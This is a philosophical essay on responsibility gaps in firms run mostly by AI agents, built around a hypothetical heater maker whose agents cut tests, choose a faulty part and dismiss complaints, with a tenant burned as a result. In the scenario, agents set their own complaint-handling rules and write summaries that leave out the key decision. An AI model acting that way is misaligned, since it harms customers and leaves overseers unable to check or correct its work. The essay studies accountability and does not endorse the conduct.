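Suppose a man's wife dies during an operation that the surgeon performed perfectly. He may badly want the surgeon to lose her job. The hospital owes him kindness and an explanation, but not the surgeon's dismissal. Likewise, wanting someone at the heater firm to suffer does not give the tenants a right to it.

Danaher largely concedes this. Retributivists think justice fails when someone who deserves punishment escapes it, but in a retribution gap nobody deserves punishment. He therefore describes the gap as a mismatch between what people want and what would be right. He thinks the mismatch matters because of what people may do about it.

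*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the wish for retribution itself. It treats retributive intuitions as deontological, meaning roughly that they concern what is right or owed regardless of the consequences, and applies a debunking argument to them. Such an argument tries to show that a belief comes from a source that gives us no reason to trust it. For example, a woman might stop distrusting a new colleague once she realises that she distrusts him only because he looks like a boy who bullied her at school.

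If an argument of this kind succeeds, people should try to resist the wish to punish rather than look for ways to satisfy it. But it is hard to see how the argument could apply only to harm caused by robots. The same intuitions lie behind the belief that a murderer deserves prison, and most people will want a very strong argument before they give up that belief. The simpler reply about the surgeon avoids this problem because it does not deny that people can deserve punishment.

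By Danaher's standard, then, a human member could close a retribution gap only if they had been at least grossly negligent. If everyone at the firm took reasonable care, the gap would remain, but that is no reason to wish that one of them had behaved worse.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Danaher's first step is a prediction about ordinary people, and psychologists have begun to test claims like it. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) compared blame for a human, a company and a robot. They recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the 513 who passed an attention check and did not rush. Each participant read a story in which "Jarvis" manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about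 the pollution, and in whether the season was dry and many people fell ill or rainy and nobody did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

They judged the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. By far the biggest influence on blame was whether Jarvis knew about the pollution.

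Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human who can take responsibility, so they blame the robot less. This would fit Danaher's account well, but the experiment did not test the explanation. The drop in blame was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

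Blaming a robot differs from wanting to punish it, and Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Their main study had 3,315 participants in the United States, and they repeated it with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harmful act committed by a supervised or fully autonomous AI program, robot or human in medicine or war.

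On a four-point scale, the average wish to punish was 1.42 for AI programs and robots and 2.41 for humans. People seem to have disagreed sharply about whether punishing a machine makes any sense. If the four answers were scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average for machines and its reported standard deviation of 1.28 imply that about seven in ten participants chose the lowest or highest answer rather than one in between.

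Participants also doubted that punishing the machine would achieve retribution (an average of −0.89 on a five-point scale centred on zero) or deter future offences (−0.75). They were more hopeful that the machine could learn from what it had done (0.55). This supports Danaher's suspicion that people who punish a robot will not feel satisfied, because many of those who want to do it apparently don't believe it would achieve what they want.

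The participants also wanted to punish people and companies connected to the machine. They thought a supervisor deserved more punishment when the story described the machine as supervised rather than autonomous. So the public might want to punish Ben because his job is to review decisions, without asking whether he had time to review them properly.

Neither study settles how strong these feelings are. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which examines people in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the earlier evidence as mixed and apparently dependent on context. Some experiments found that people judge AI systems more leniently than humans, while others found equal or greater blame. Participants in the studies by Stuart and Kneer and by Lima and colleagues were also reading about strangers, and a tenant who has been burned may want punishment much more than they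 did.

### Answering and reporting

The tenants have a better claim to an answer than to a punishment, because someone can owe an answer without having done wrong. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, understands answering as giving one's own justifying reasons for what one did. This differs from reporting what happened. A pedestrian who watched a crash may describe it better than the driver can, but only the driver can say why she overtook on a bend.

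The agents made most of the decisions about the heater, so the tenants might want to question them. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that AI systems cannot answer in the required sense. He starts from what Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, and describes two ways they can be out of place. A passenger who spills coffee on his neighbour because of turbulence has an excuse, although he is generally a responsible person. A small child is exempt because she does not yet have the abilities that responsibility requires.

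Tollon thinks AI systems are exempt because they do not form judgements. They can at most explain how they produced an output. A justification would have to show that the output was appropriate by some standard outside the system, such as the law or a duty to customers.

He was discussing systems such as medical diagnostic tools. The heater firm's agents could write the tenants a fluent paragraph about cost, risk and customers' interests, which makes his claim less obvious than it was in 2022. But that paragraph would be an answer only if those considerations had guided the decision and the agent could recognise that it had weighed them badly. If the agents lack moral grasp, they may be able to produce a justification but not to offer it as their own.

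Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, thinks even imperfect answers from machines are worth having. The severance problem, which he takes from Danaher's later work, is that automation can cut the connection between what people do and what happens to them, a connection they need to live meaningful lives. Tigard applies it to everyday frustrations. When a program refuses someone a loan and nobody can say why, she loses some control over her own affairs. His remedy is "technological answerability", a machine's capacity to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. He does not think this would make the machine responsible in the full human sense.

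An agent that could tell the tenants why it classed the complaints as misuse might well relieve some of their frustration. But Tollon points out that companies could give answers that satisfy people while glossing over ethical problems in their systems. A soothing reply from the heater firm's agents could make the tenants less likely to ask who had allowed the agents to close complaints by themselves.

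Tigard contrasts his proposal with that of the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that only humans can give reasons and that a human should therefore answer on the system's behalf. People who put a human contact in an AI-run firm hope for roughly this. But a contact who had nothing to do with a decision can at best pass on someone else's reasons, so she is only a spokesperson unless she also has something of her own to answer for.

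### Answerable without being at fault

Kiener argues that many people have something to answer for when AI causes harm, even if none of them is at fault. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but if he shrugged and said the accident had nothing to do with him, the parents would be right to be appalled.

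Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable, meaning that he must answer although he did nothing wrong. He proposes that a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- the person caused the harm or contributed to it; and
- the person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't do it, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologising. The lorry driver did everything his duty of care required, but he was trying to avoid hurting anyone, and he failed. Kiener thinks the next best thing is for him to face the parents, explain how he was driving and assure them that he takes what happened seriously.

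Shoemaker, whose account of answerability both Tigard and Tollon rely on, disagrees about the driver. In his view, people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect any judgement the driver made. The driver did not decide to hit anyone and has no reason to drive differently in future.

Kiener's conditions also apply to harms with many causes. He imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather, and whose owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, but neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that the software's engineer and the car's owner must both answer for the whole crash. The size of a person's contribution may affect how strong their duty to answer is and whom the victims should ask first, but even a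 small contribution makes a person answerable.

Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap, because so many people contribute to a typical AI system. But making all of them answer would be impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unfair.

The heater firm has no such crowd, since the tenants could question all three of its human members in an afternoon. Ben is answerable if he approved the thermostat, since his job is to guard against dangerous products. Ana clearly had a duty of care, but it is hard to find anything she did that contributed to the burns. She may still be answerable, because Kiener claims that his two conditions are sufficient for answerability, not that they are necessary. Most of the answerable people are outside the firm, such as the thermostat's manufacturer and the developers of the AI model.

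### Responsibility or a duty to explain?

Some philosophers will object that the duty to explain that Kiener describes is not a form of responsibility. Witnesses have a duty to explain what they saw, but nobody thinks this makes them responsible for the crime.

Kiener has a good reply in the case of the lorry driver. Suppose the police have already given the parents a complete report that clears him. They know everything he could tell them, but Kiener thinks they are still entitled to hear it from him. A witness is usually excused once the court has all of his evidence, but the driver still owes the parents an answer because they also want the person who killed their child to acknowledge it. This is more than a duty to explain, and it seems right to call it a kind of responsibility.

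But this may not be the kind of answer the tenants are missing. Kiener allows that the driver, if blameless, can answer just by saying that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Suppose Ben and Chloe each say this to the tenants, sincerely and correctly. Each has then answered for the burns, as Kiener requires, but each can give reasons only for their own conduct. Ben can say why he trusted a summary, and Chloe can say why she wanted a cheaper heater. Neither has given a reason for shortening the test plan, because neither decided to shorten it.

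This problem doesn't arise for the lorry driver, because he made every decision about how to drive. In the heater firm, two people are answerable for the outcome, but there can still be an answerability gap for the agents' decisions.

Kiener also makes the bolder claim that if society had a fair and workable system for making people answer, it might not need any other kind of responsibility in cases like these. He thinks blame would still be appropriate when the answers revealed a fault. But he challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain what is missing if everyone has answered and nobody turns out to be at fault.

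One possible response is that, in the heater firm's case, honest answers might only confirm that no person made the decisions the tenants would have blamed a safety manager for. If the tenants' wish to blame someone was reasonable before they heard the answers, it is hard to see why hearing them would make that wish unreasonable.

### What Chloe can tell the tenants

Chloe is answerable on Kiener's account because she contributed to the burns by asking for a cheaper heater and her job includes guarding against dangerous products. Her decision not to halt the line may also count, although Kiener leaves aside when people are responsible for what they fail to do. How well she can answer depends on what she can find out about the agents' work.

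If she has complete logs of it, she can take the tenants through every step from her request to the faulty heater. She can also go beyond explanation in Tollon's sense and judge the agents' recorded reasons. She might say that dropping a test because earlier models had passed it was a poor decision, since this model had a new part. But she would be assessing a decision she did not make, as a judge or an inspector might. The logs also may not show what drove the decision. Tigard cites legal and technical experts who warn that access to a learning system's code and data may not be enough to reproduce or predict its behaviour.

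If Chloe could have read the logs before the fire, the tenants can also ask why she didn't. She might reply that nobody could read everything the agents produced in a day. Even if that is true, the tenants can ask why she was willing to run a product line that nobody could follow.

If she has only the agents' summaries, she can tell the tenants that the thermostat met its specification and that the agents blamed the complaints on misuse. She cannot say whether any agent connected the new part with the shorter tests, because the summaries come from the same agents that failed to make the connection. She knows less about this than an eyewitness, who at least saw what happened. She must still answer for relying on the summaries, though she might have had good reason to, for instance if she had regularly checked a sample against the full records and found them accurate.

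Now suppose Chloe joined the firm after the agents had chosen the thermostat and shortened the tests, but before the complaints arrived. She can't give her own reasons for those earlier decisions, but she can explain why she let the line continue once customers began to report overheating. If she reviewed the product when she arrived and decided to keep it, she has made part of the earlier decision her own, and she owes the tenants her reasons for keeping it.

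If Chloe joined only after the fire, she contributed nothing to the burns. With complete logs, she could give the tenants a far better account of them than if she had been there all along and had only summaries. But she could only report on the burns and express the firm's regret, not answer for them herself. She would be answerable if she left the remaining heaters on sale and another one caught fire.

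## Do organizations made up only of humans have the same gap?

The heater firm might have sold the same dangerous heater if people had done all 61 jobs. A purchasing clerk could have chosen the thermostat, an engineer could have shortened the test plan, and someone in customer service could have dismissed the complaints. Each would have had a decent excuse, and none would have known what the other two had done. If the all-human firm would also have a responsibility gap, then employing humans is not enough to prevent one.

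Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that human organizations are prone to responsibility gaps. His example, which Da Silva quotes, is the ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, with poor routines for checking and management. But the courts punished no one as severely as the disaster seemed to warrant, because they could not identify anyone on the ship or in the company who was seriously enough at fault.

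Pettit's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The company ran its ferry so badly that serious blame for the deaths seems due.
2. Each person involved contributed only a part, often without being able to tell what it would lead to.
3. So the blame that these people deserve falls short of the blame that seems due.

He calls the difference a shortfall and thinks the company itself can bear the missing responsibility, provided that a company can be blameworthy.

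The ferry may not be the best example. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Moen doubts it is typical, because standard gap cases involve groups with a clear organizational structure. Pettit's argument also needs more support than the courts' failure to find a culprit, since a manager can be badly at fault without leaving enough evidence to convict him.

### Is anything missing?

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, think the idea of a shortfall in responsibility is confused. If six friends pay less than their dinner bill, somebody owes more, because the bill fixes the total. Bhargava and Velasquez deny that a bad event fixes a total of responsibility in this way, and nobody may be responsible for it at all.

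They are right that nobody can infer a culprit from the deaths alone. But the ferry disaster differs from a storm because the inquiry found bad management. If one man had owned the ferry, commanded it and kept up all those poor routines himself, he would have deserved severe blame. This comparison makes it reasonable to feel that severe blame is due, even if no one deserves it. That is enough for a gap in Da Silva's sense, which doesn't require any undiscovered responsibility. So the objection works against people who treat the gap as proof that the company is to blame, but it is much weaker against the claim that there is a gap.

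Pettit also worries that if nobody held companies responsible, people would have an incentive to do harm through a company arranged so that none of them was fully to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that these people would be responsible for setting up the company with that aim. Their reply seems correct, and it would apply equally to someone who filled a firm with AI agents to escape blame, but it does not cover founders who only wanted to make heaters cheaply.

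### Members with heavier duties

Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, agrees that people often sense a responsibility deficit, but argues that in most such cases particular members turn out to be responsible. In one example, a car manufacturer is considering a cheaper ignition switch. Three engineers review it. One thinks it unsafe, one thinks it safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and submit a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The board has to defer to the executive who presents the report, and it approves the switch by nine votes to one. It later triples production of the car, and six drivers die.

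The engineers judged the switch, but the board decided to build the cars without seeing the data, so everyone seems to have an excuse. Miller replies that people must take more care in an organization than they would alone, because they can do more harm there. Suppose a part has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously. A driver who buys one can ignore the risk, but a manufacturer that fits a million of them has about a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

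Members with the knowledge and authority to shape the organization's rules also have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. They must do what they reasonably can to make those rules safe, as the owner of a dangerous dog must restrain it. Miller therefore blames whoever designed the approval process, which had only three reviewers, no room for a dissenting opinion and no appeal. The senior engineer is at fault for not reconsidering when his colleagues had doubts, and the other two are at fault for not raising their doubts outside official channels. But one of them would not be to blame if she had protested to everyone she could reach and her bosses had demoted her for it.

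This account is convincing for the ignition switch, because the approval process was plainly bad. It is less useful when the process looked reasonable beforehand. Miller allows that the first air crash from an unexpected combination of factors may be excusable, but a second from the same cause probably means somebody took too little care. The heater fire looks more like the first crash, so the people in charge might have no serious fault to admit unless there was a second fire.

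An organization made up mostly of AI agents has a further difficulty because the agents can write rules, as Luna did with the attendance policy at Andon Market. In an all-human company, some person wrote or kept any bad rule. Suppose the heater firm's agents agreed among themselves that one agent could close complaints without a second opinion. A human is at fault for that rule only if she had enough knowledge and authority to change it. Ana has the formal authority but almost none of the knowledge. Chloe might have had both if she had asked how the agents handled complaints, so on Miller's view her failure to ask may be a more serious fault than it would be for someone with less power. Miller also thinks the makers of AI agents have duties of this kind, covering how they design the agents and whether they release them at all.

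### A launch that most of the panel opposed

Some gaps in human organizations come from the way a group combines its members' opinions. Suppose a panel of Chloe and two agents decides each launch at the heater firm. The panel approves a launch if the tests are adequate and the supplier is reliable, and it settles each of these two questions by majority vote.

| | Tests adequate? | Supplier reliable? | Own view of the launch |
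|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | For |
| Chloe | Yes | No | Against |
| Second agent | No | Yes | Against |
| Panel | Yes | Yes | For |

The panel launches the heater although two of its three members would have refused. This is a smaller version of the pay-cut case. Philosophers call the problem the discursive dilemma, and it does not depend on AI. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) illustrates it with three judges who vote on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The paper traces early versions of the dilemma to works from 1922 and 1952.

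Suppose the supplier's thermostat then sticks and burns someone. Chloe, the only human on the panel, was right about the supplier, but her vote against it lost two to one. After that, she could have stopped the launch and prevented the burns only by voting that the tests were inadequate. She believed they were adequate, so that vote would have misreported her view.

It would be harsh to blame Chloe for voting honestly. If members voted just to get the launch decision they wanted, the panel would no longer find out what they thought of the tests. If she had been sure that the heater would burn someone, stopping the launch would easily have justified a false vote, but she probably only had doubts.

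Chloe may still be at fault for what she did outside the vote. On Miller's account, she should have pressed her doubts elsewhere, as the engineers should have. In the heater firm as it actually works, she can also halt a product line, so she could have voted honestly and then halted the launch. The dilemma gives her a good excuse only if the panel's decision is final and nobody would have listened to her.

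The panel could avoid this result by voting directly on the launch, which would lose two votes to one. But it would then have no agreed reason to give the supplier, since a majority thought the tests adequate and a majority thought the supplier reliable. Replacing the two agents with people would not change any of this.

### Three votes out of sixty-one

The firm could drop the panel and let all 61 members vote on each launch, with 31 votes needed. If Ana, Ben and Chloe agree to vote together, they decide the result only when 28, 29 or 30 agents vote yes. If 31 or more agents vote yes, the launch goes ahead whatever the humans do. If 27 or fewer do, it fails even with all three human votes.

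How often this happens depends on how the agents vote. If each agent votes as if by tossing a fair coin, independently of the others, the chance is about 31%. The three humans among the 61 members then have the same influence as any three agents would if those agents voted together and everyone else tossed coins. A single human voting alone would decide the result about 10% of the time.

| How the 58 agents vote | Chance that the three humans decide |
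|---|---|
| Independently, each with a 50% chance of voting yes | 31% |
| Independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes | 10% |
| Independently, each with a 70% chance of voting yes | 0.2% |
| All alike | 0% |

Even a moderate leaning among the agents leaves the humans with almost no influence. The last row is the most worrying if the agents are copies of the same AI model, since copies tend to share blind spots, as Anthropic saw with its two shop agents. Suppose every agent is as likely to vote yes as no, but they always vote the same way. The agents' vote is then always 58 to 0, so the humans never decide the outcome.

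A person can be to blame even without any influence over the result. If Ana, Ben and Chloe had known that the heater was dangerous and voted for it anyway, the fact that 58 agents also voted for it would not excuse them. But if they had voted against the launch and lost, it would be hard to blame them for the vote. Unless the agents or someone outside the firm were to blame, the culpability gap would then be as wide as if the firm had no human members.

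### A dictator or divided responsibility

*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) proves that, for a large class of situations, a group's decision procedure, such as a voting rule, can exclude both responsibility voids and fragmented responsibility only if it has a dictator, a single member who determines the group's decision. A void occurs when nobody is responsible for an outcome that results from what several people did. Responsibility is fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome.

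The proof depends on some assumptions, which Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, and a companion paper describe:

- All members judge the options at the same time, using criteria that someone has fixed in advance.
- A member counts as able to have done otherwise if she did not take the action that was most effective in preventing the outcome.

The assumption about effectiveness is needed because hardly anyone in such a vote can guarantee that an outcome will not occur. Chloe's most effective action on the panel was to vote no on both questions. She didn't, so she counts as having been able to do otherwise, as long as others could reasonably expect her to vote dishonestly.

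To exclude both voids and fragmentation, the firm could make Chloe the dictator. She alone would decide each launch, and the agents would only advise her. Each decision would then clearly be hers. But for launches, at least, the firm would no longer be AI-run, and Chloe could still have an excuse. If she relied on an agent's summary that left out the shortened test plan, she would have had full control over the launch without knowing what she was launching. To keep her informed, the firm would have to slow down to her reading speed. If an agent were the dictator instead, the decision would belong entirely to a member that may not be able to deserve blame.

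The firm could instead accept fragmentation. Many organizations do, and it often works well enough. A hospital can hold one doctor responsible for a diagnosis and another for the operation. In the heater firm, however, fragmentation could leave no human responsible for the important part. Suppose the members who accept a finding are responsible for it. On the panel, Chloe and the first agent accepted the tests, but only the two agents accepted the supplier, whose thermostat caused the burns. Fragmentation also suits harms that come from one identifiable mistake. In the original story, the danger came from a combination of three decisions, so nobody might be responsible for the combination even if someone were responsible for each decision.

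### Acting in turn

Members of a firm usually act one after another, and this changes who could have prevented a harm. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study groups in which each member acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier members did. Under their strict definition, a member is responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did.

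In one of their examples, a woman and two men enter a dance competition in which each team must send out a woman and a man in the same colour. They choose their costumes separately, pick three different colours, and face disqualification. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible. If the men choose first and the woman chooses last, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if the team fails. Similarly, if Chloe votes last on the launch panel and can see the agents' votes, she can stop the launch, though still only by misreporting her view of the tests.

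Deciding in order doesn't always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both the clemency board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. The board could not have guaranteed his survival, because the governor might also have refused, and the governor could not overrule the board. A heater firm that recalled products only when both Ana and a safety agent agreed would have the same problem. If either could order a recall alone, both would be responsible for failing to order one. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion and warn that it can lead each party to leave the task to the other, as the teachers did on the school trip.

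Other work connects gaps with "elected dictatorships", procedures in which, however events unfold, some member can at some point settle the decision either way. Jiang and Naumov report a proof by Naumov and Tao that when members act in several rounds and can see all that has happened so far, the elected dictatorships are exactly the procedures without gaps. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) gives the United States Senate as an example of a procedure that is not an elected dictatorship. The Vice President is a dictator when the senators tie, but when they don't, there is a gap. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that a procedure without diffusion must also be an elected dictatorship, and that if there are only two members, one of them must simply be the dictator.

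These results are less discouraging than they sound, because the injured tenants care only about the harmful outcome, and a power to stop the launch is enough to prevent it. An elected dictator has to be able to force either outcome because the theory covers responsibility for both. If Chloe can veto the launch in every case, she could always have prevented the harm, even though she cannot force a launch.

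Being able to prevent a harm is not enough to deserve blame for it. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a driver brakes for a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time runs into him. On the strict definition, he is responsible for the collision because he could have driven on, and the lorry driver is not. Yet few people would blame him for stopping at a traffic light. Conversely, the clemency board seems open to blame for refusing an innocent man, even though it could not have guaranteed his survival. The formal results are therefore best read as a check on whether anyone had enough control, and they leave open the question of knowledge.

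Even this check can be hard. If each of the 61 members makes a single yes-or-no choice, there are about 2.3 quintillion possible combinations. A simple majority rule is easy to analyse, but Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether a procedure is free of gaps, even when every member acts only once and in a fixed order, belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than "NP-complete" problems. There is therefore probably no efficient general method. A firm whose agents keep changing who does what might be unable to tell whether its current arrangement has a gap.

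When no one is responsible for a harm, someone may still be responsible for the fact that no one is. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They imagine two factories on a river, each with enough waste to kill all the fish. The upstream factory dumps its waste first, and then the downstream factory does too. Neither is responsible for the deaths, because neither could have saved the fish by holding back. If the upstream factory had held back, the other might still have dumped its waste, and by the time the downstream factory acted, the fish were already going to die. But if the upstream factory had held back, the downstream factory would have been fully responsible for any deaths, so the upstream factory is responsible for the gap.

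If nobody is responsible for the gap, someone may be responsible for that, and so on at higher levels. Jiang and Naumov prove that in a group of *n* members who act in turn, there is always a responsible member at one of the first *n* levels. This guarantee is limited, because in a group of 61, that member might be responsible only at the fortieth level and might be an AI agent.

At the second level, though, the idea is close to common sense about management. A conference reviewer who never reads an assigned paper is at fault, but if nobody assigned the paper, the chair is at fault. Similarly, the tenants could ask who should have told somebody to consider the thermostat, the tests and the complaints together. In an all-human firm, this would be one of Miller's caretakers. In the heater firm, it might be Chloe or the planning agent that divided up her request.

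### Many hands

The difficulty of finding one responsible person among many long predates AI agents. In 1980 Thompson called it the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible. Pettit's shortfall goes further, since it allows that a group may be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a problem of "no hands" and think both conclusions are drawn too quickly. In the published version, they assign responsibility to individuals by asking whether one could reasonably demand that each of them should have acted otherwise.

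Many hands and responsibility gaps often occur together, but they are different problems. Da Silva points out that a gap can arise with only three people, as in the pay-cut case. There can also be many hands without a gap. If a hundred employees knowingly falsify safety records, there are plenty of people to blame, though investigators may need years to work out who did what.

Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap from new AI systems reduces to problems that organizations already had. Depending on how we understand AI agency, either the gap is an instance of the problem of many hands, or we have to stop looking for a responsible individual and accept that collectives can be responsible. On this view, philosophers should study the ferry company first to understand the heater firm.

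The two firms still differ in some respects. In the all-human heater firm, the clerk, the engineer and the person who dismissed the complaints might each deserve a mild reproach. If AI agents do those jobs and lack moral grasp, nobody deserves those reproaches, so the culpability gap is somewhat wider. The difference is greater when the tenants ask for an explanation. The engineer can tell them why she dropped the checks, and if her reasons were poor, she can recognise that and say so.

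## Can human members make the organization itself blameworthy?

Pettit argued that the ferry company could deserve blame for the disaster even though its staff did not. The tenants might take the same view of the heater firm, which as a whole chose the cheaper thermostat, dropped the checks and dismissed the complaints, although no single member did all three. But everyone in the ferry company could understand why it is wrong to risk passengers' lives, while only three of the heater firm's 61 members certainly understand such things. Philosophers disagree about whether three are enough, and some doubt that a blameworthy firm needs any human members.

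### A firm that can tell right from wrong

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, first argues that some organizations really are agents:

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how certain organized groups behave unless they treat them as agents with goals.
2. If explaining how something behaves requires ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has the property.
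3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

Economists, for instance, explain what companies do by supposing that they pursue profit. Striking workers don't qualify, because their individual aims explain the strike. The heater firm probably does, because a rival could predict its next price better by asking what the firm is trying to achieve than by studying its 61 members.

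Moral responsibility requires more than agency. A guard dog, for example, is an agent, but people don't hold it morally responsible. List therefore adds three conditions, adapted from his 2011 book with Pettit. Two are versions of the control and knowledge conditions, and an agent meets the knowledge condition if it has reasonable access to the relevant information. The third is moral agency, which requires the ability to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements.

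A company can achieve moral agency through its procedures, for example with an ethics committee whose findings change what the company does. Outsiders can then challenge the company with moral reasons and get reasons in return. Pettit calls such an organization "conversable". A referee asked List whether a company is conversable only because its human members are. He replied that this does not matter, since other mechanisms could do the same. List describes companies as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. He sees no reason in principle why later AI systems could not be conversable, though he does not claim that today's are. On this view, a firm without humans could deserve blame.

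The heater firm meets the knowledge condition more easily than any of its members. Its records contained the new part, the missing checks and the complaints. Nobody had considered them together, but an agent with the right instruction could have done so in minutes. The firm also had control, since it could have bought the more expensive thermostat.

Moral agency is the condition in doubt. A compliance agent that checked every decision against a set of banned practices would catch a bribe, but such checking is not moral judgement. Suppose instead that a fire officer wrote to say that people will always dry laundry on heaters, and an agent saw why this mattered and stopped the production line, although no rule covered the case. That would be better evidence of moral judgement. If the firm reliably responded to reasons in this way, List would have a good case for treating it as a moral agent,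 even if no human ever read the letter.

List proposes that regulators allow powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to bear responsibility. He does not argue that the firm must be responsible because somebody has to be. A hurricane that causes enormous damage is not to blame for it, even if no person is at fault.

### Feeling remorse

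Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, thinks that conditions like List's count too many things as blameworthy. Complex machines can reach conclusions about what someone should do, consult evidence and choose between options. The doubt about whether they truly understand what they are judging also arises for companies, and anyone who accepts a company's procedures as understanding should accept a machine's too. Yet Collins holds that present-day machines are not blameworthy, so she concludes that blameworthiness also requires sentience, the ability to feel.

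She supports this partly with Sparrow's claim that punishment requires a subject that can suffer. She also relies on two claims about blame. The first is that blame aims to make the wrongdoer feel remorse, so it is out of place with anything that cannot feel it. The second is that we can blame only those we could forgive, and can forgive only those capable of sincere remorse.

Collins therefore adds a fourth condition, which she calls moral self-awareness. This is a felt awareness that "I have done wrong", or am doing wrong, or will. A company has no feelings apart from its members' feelings, but she thinks that a member can have this one on its behalf. The member must be aware that "I" did wrong, where "I" refers to the company, and must have this awareness:

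- within the remit of her role;
- because of her role;
- while performing her role; and
- while adopting the company's point of view.

Collins gives the example of a university that falls in the international rankings. A lecturer who doesn't personally care about rankings may still feel humiliated at work, because the university's culture expects its staff to care. Collins attributes this humiliation to the university. The lecturer's hunger before lunch remains her own, since her role doesn't require it. Collins also argues that groups with such emotions can have some moral rights of their own, which many readers will find hard to accept.

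In the heater firm, Chloe might painfully realize, while writing to the tenants, that "we should never have put those complaints down to misuse". If she thinks this as the firm's representative, Collins would say that the firm is aware of having done wrong. The firm doesn't have to feel remorse to be blameworthy, because the capacity for it is enough.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes two objections to requiring consciousness. The first is that small children are conscious, yet we don't usually hold them responsible. This doesn't count against Collins, who requires sentience in addition to other conditions. The second, stronger objection is that people blame and boycott companies they know are not conscious, so consciousness does not seem necessary for blame. But the boycotted companies had staff who could feel ashamed, so the practice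 supports Collins equally well. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether people would blame a company with no human members or merely avoid it, as they would avoid a brand of car with bad brakes.

In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, Hess (2018) defends a view closer to List's. Hess considers three increasingly demanding accounts of moral agency in Kant's sense and concludes that firms can satisfy all of them without consciousness. The programme for the Institute for Ethics in AI's July 2025 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, lists a keynote by Hess titled "Humans in the Noose: Organizational Structure as AI Technology".

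Hess and Collins may disagree less than it appears. Collins accepts that a group's decision procedures are enough to give it duties, and she requires sentience only for blame. If both are right, a firm without humans could owe the tenants a safe heater and fail in that duty, but resenting the firm would make no sense. The tenants would probably find this unsatisfying, since the firm would have done wrong and a culpability gap would remain.

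### Moral grasp in the right place

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, also thinks that companies depend on their human members, but for a grasp of moral matters rather than for remorse. Boeing can grasp moral matters through its members, just as it builds aircraft through them. Its staff can recognise that "we" cut too many corners, and Boeing can act on this by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. If AI agents took over most jobs at Boeing, it could still grasp moral matters through the remaining humans.

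However, Storrs-Fox argues that an agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that act. For example, a thoughtful man who breaks a neighbour's window while sleepwalking is not culpable, because he could not use his moral grasp while asleep. A mixed group meets this condition only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. Storrs-Fox warns that many mixed groups will not meet it, and so will not be culpable however badly they act.

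The heater firm's decisions meet this condition to different degrees. If Ben approved the thermostat, a human took part in that decision, though he could not apply much moral understanding in 72 seconds. No human took part when the agents shortened the test plan or closed the complaints. Keeping the heater on sale is the firm's most plausible culpable act, because Chloe could have halted the line and would have seen why she should if anyone had shown her the complaints.

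But it is unclear what "could" means here. If a formal power is enough, Ana's right to overrule decisions might make the firm culpable for everything it does, whereas if a human must actually have considered the act, the firm is culpable for almost nothing. Storrs-Fox leaves open exactly which roles humans must fill, and we would also need to know how much control those roles require in practice. The same 2025 workshop programme lists a talk by him called "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?"

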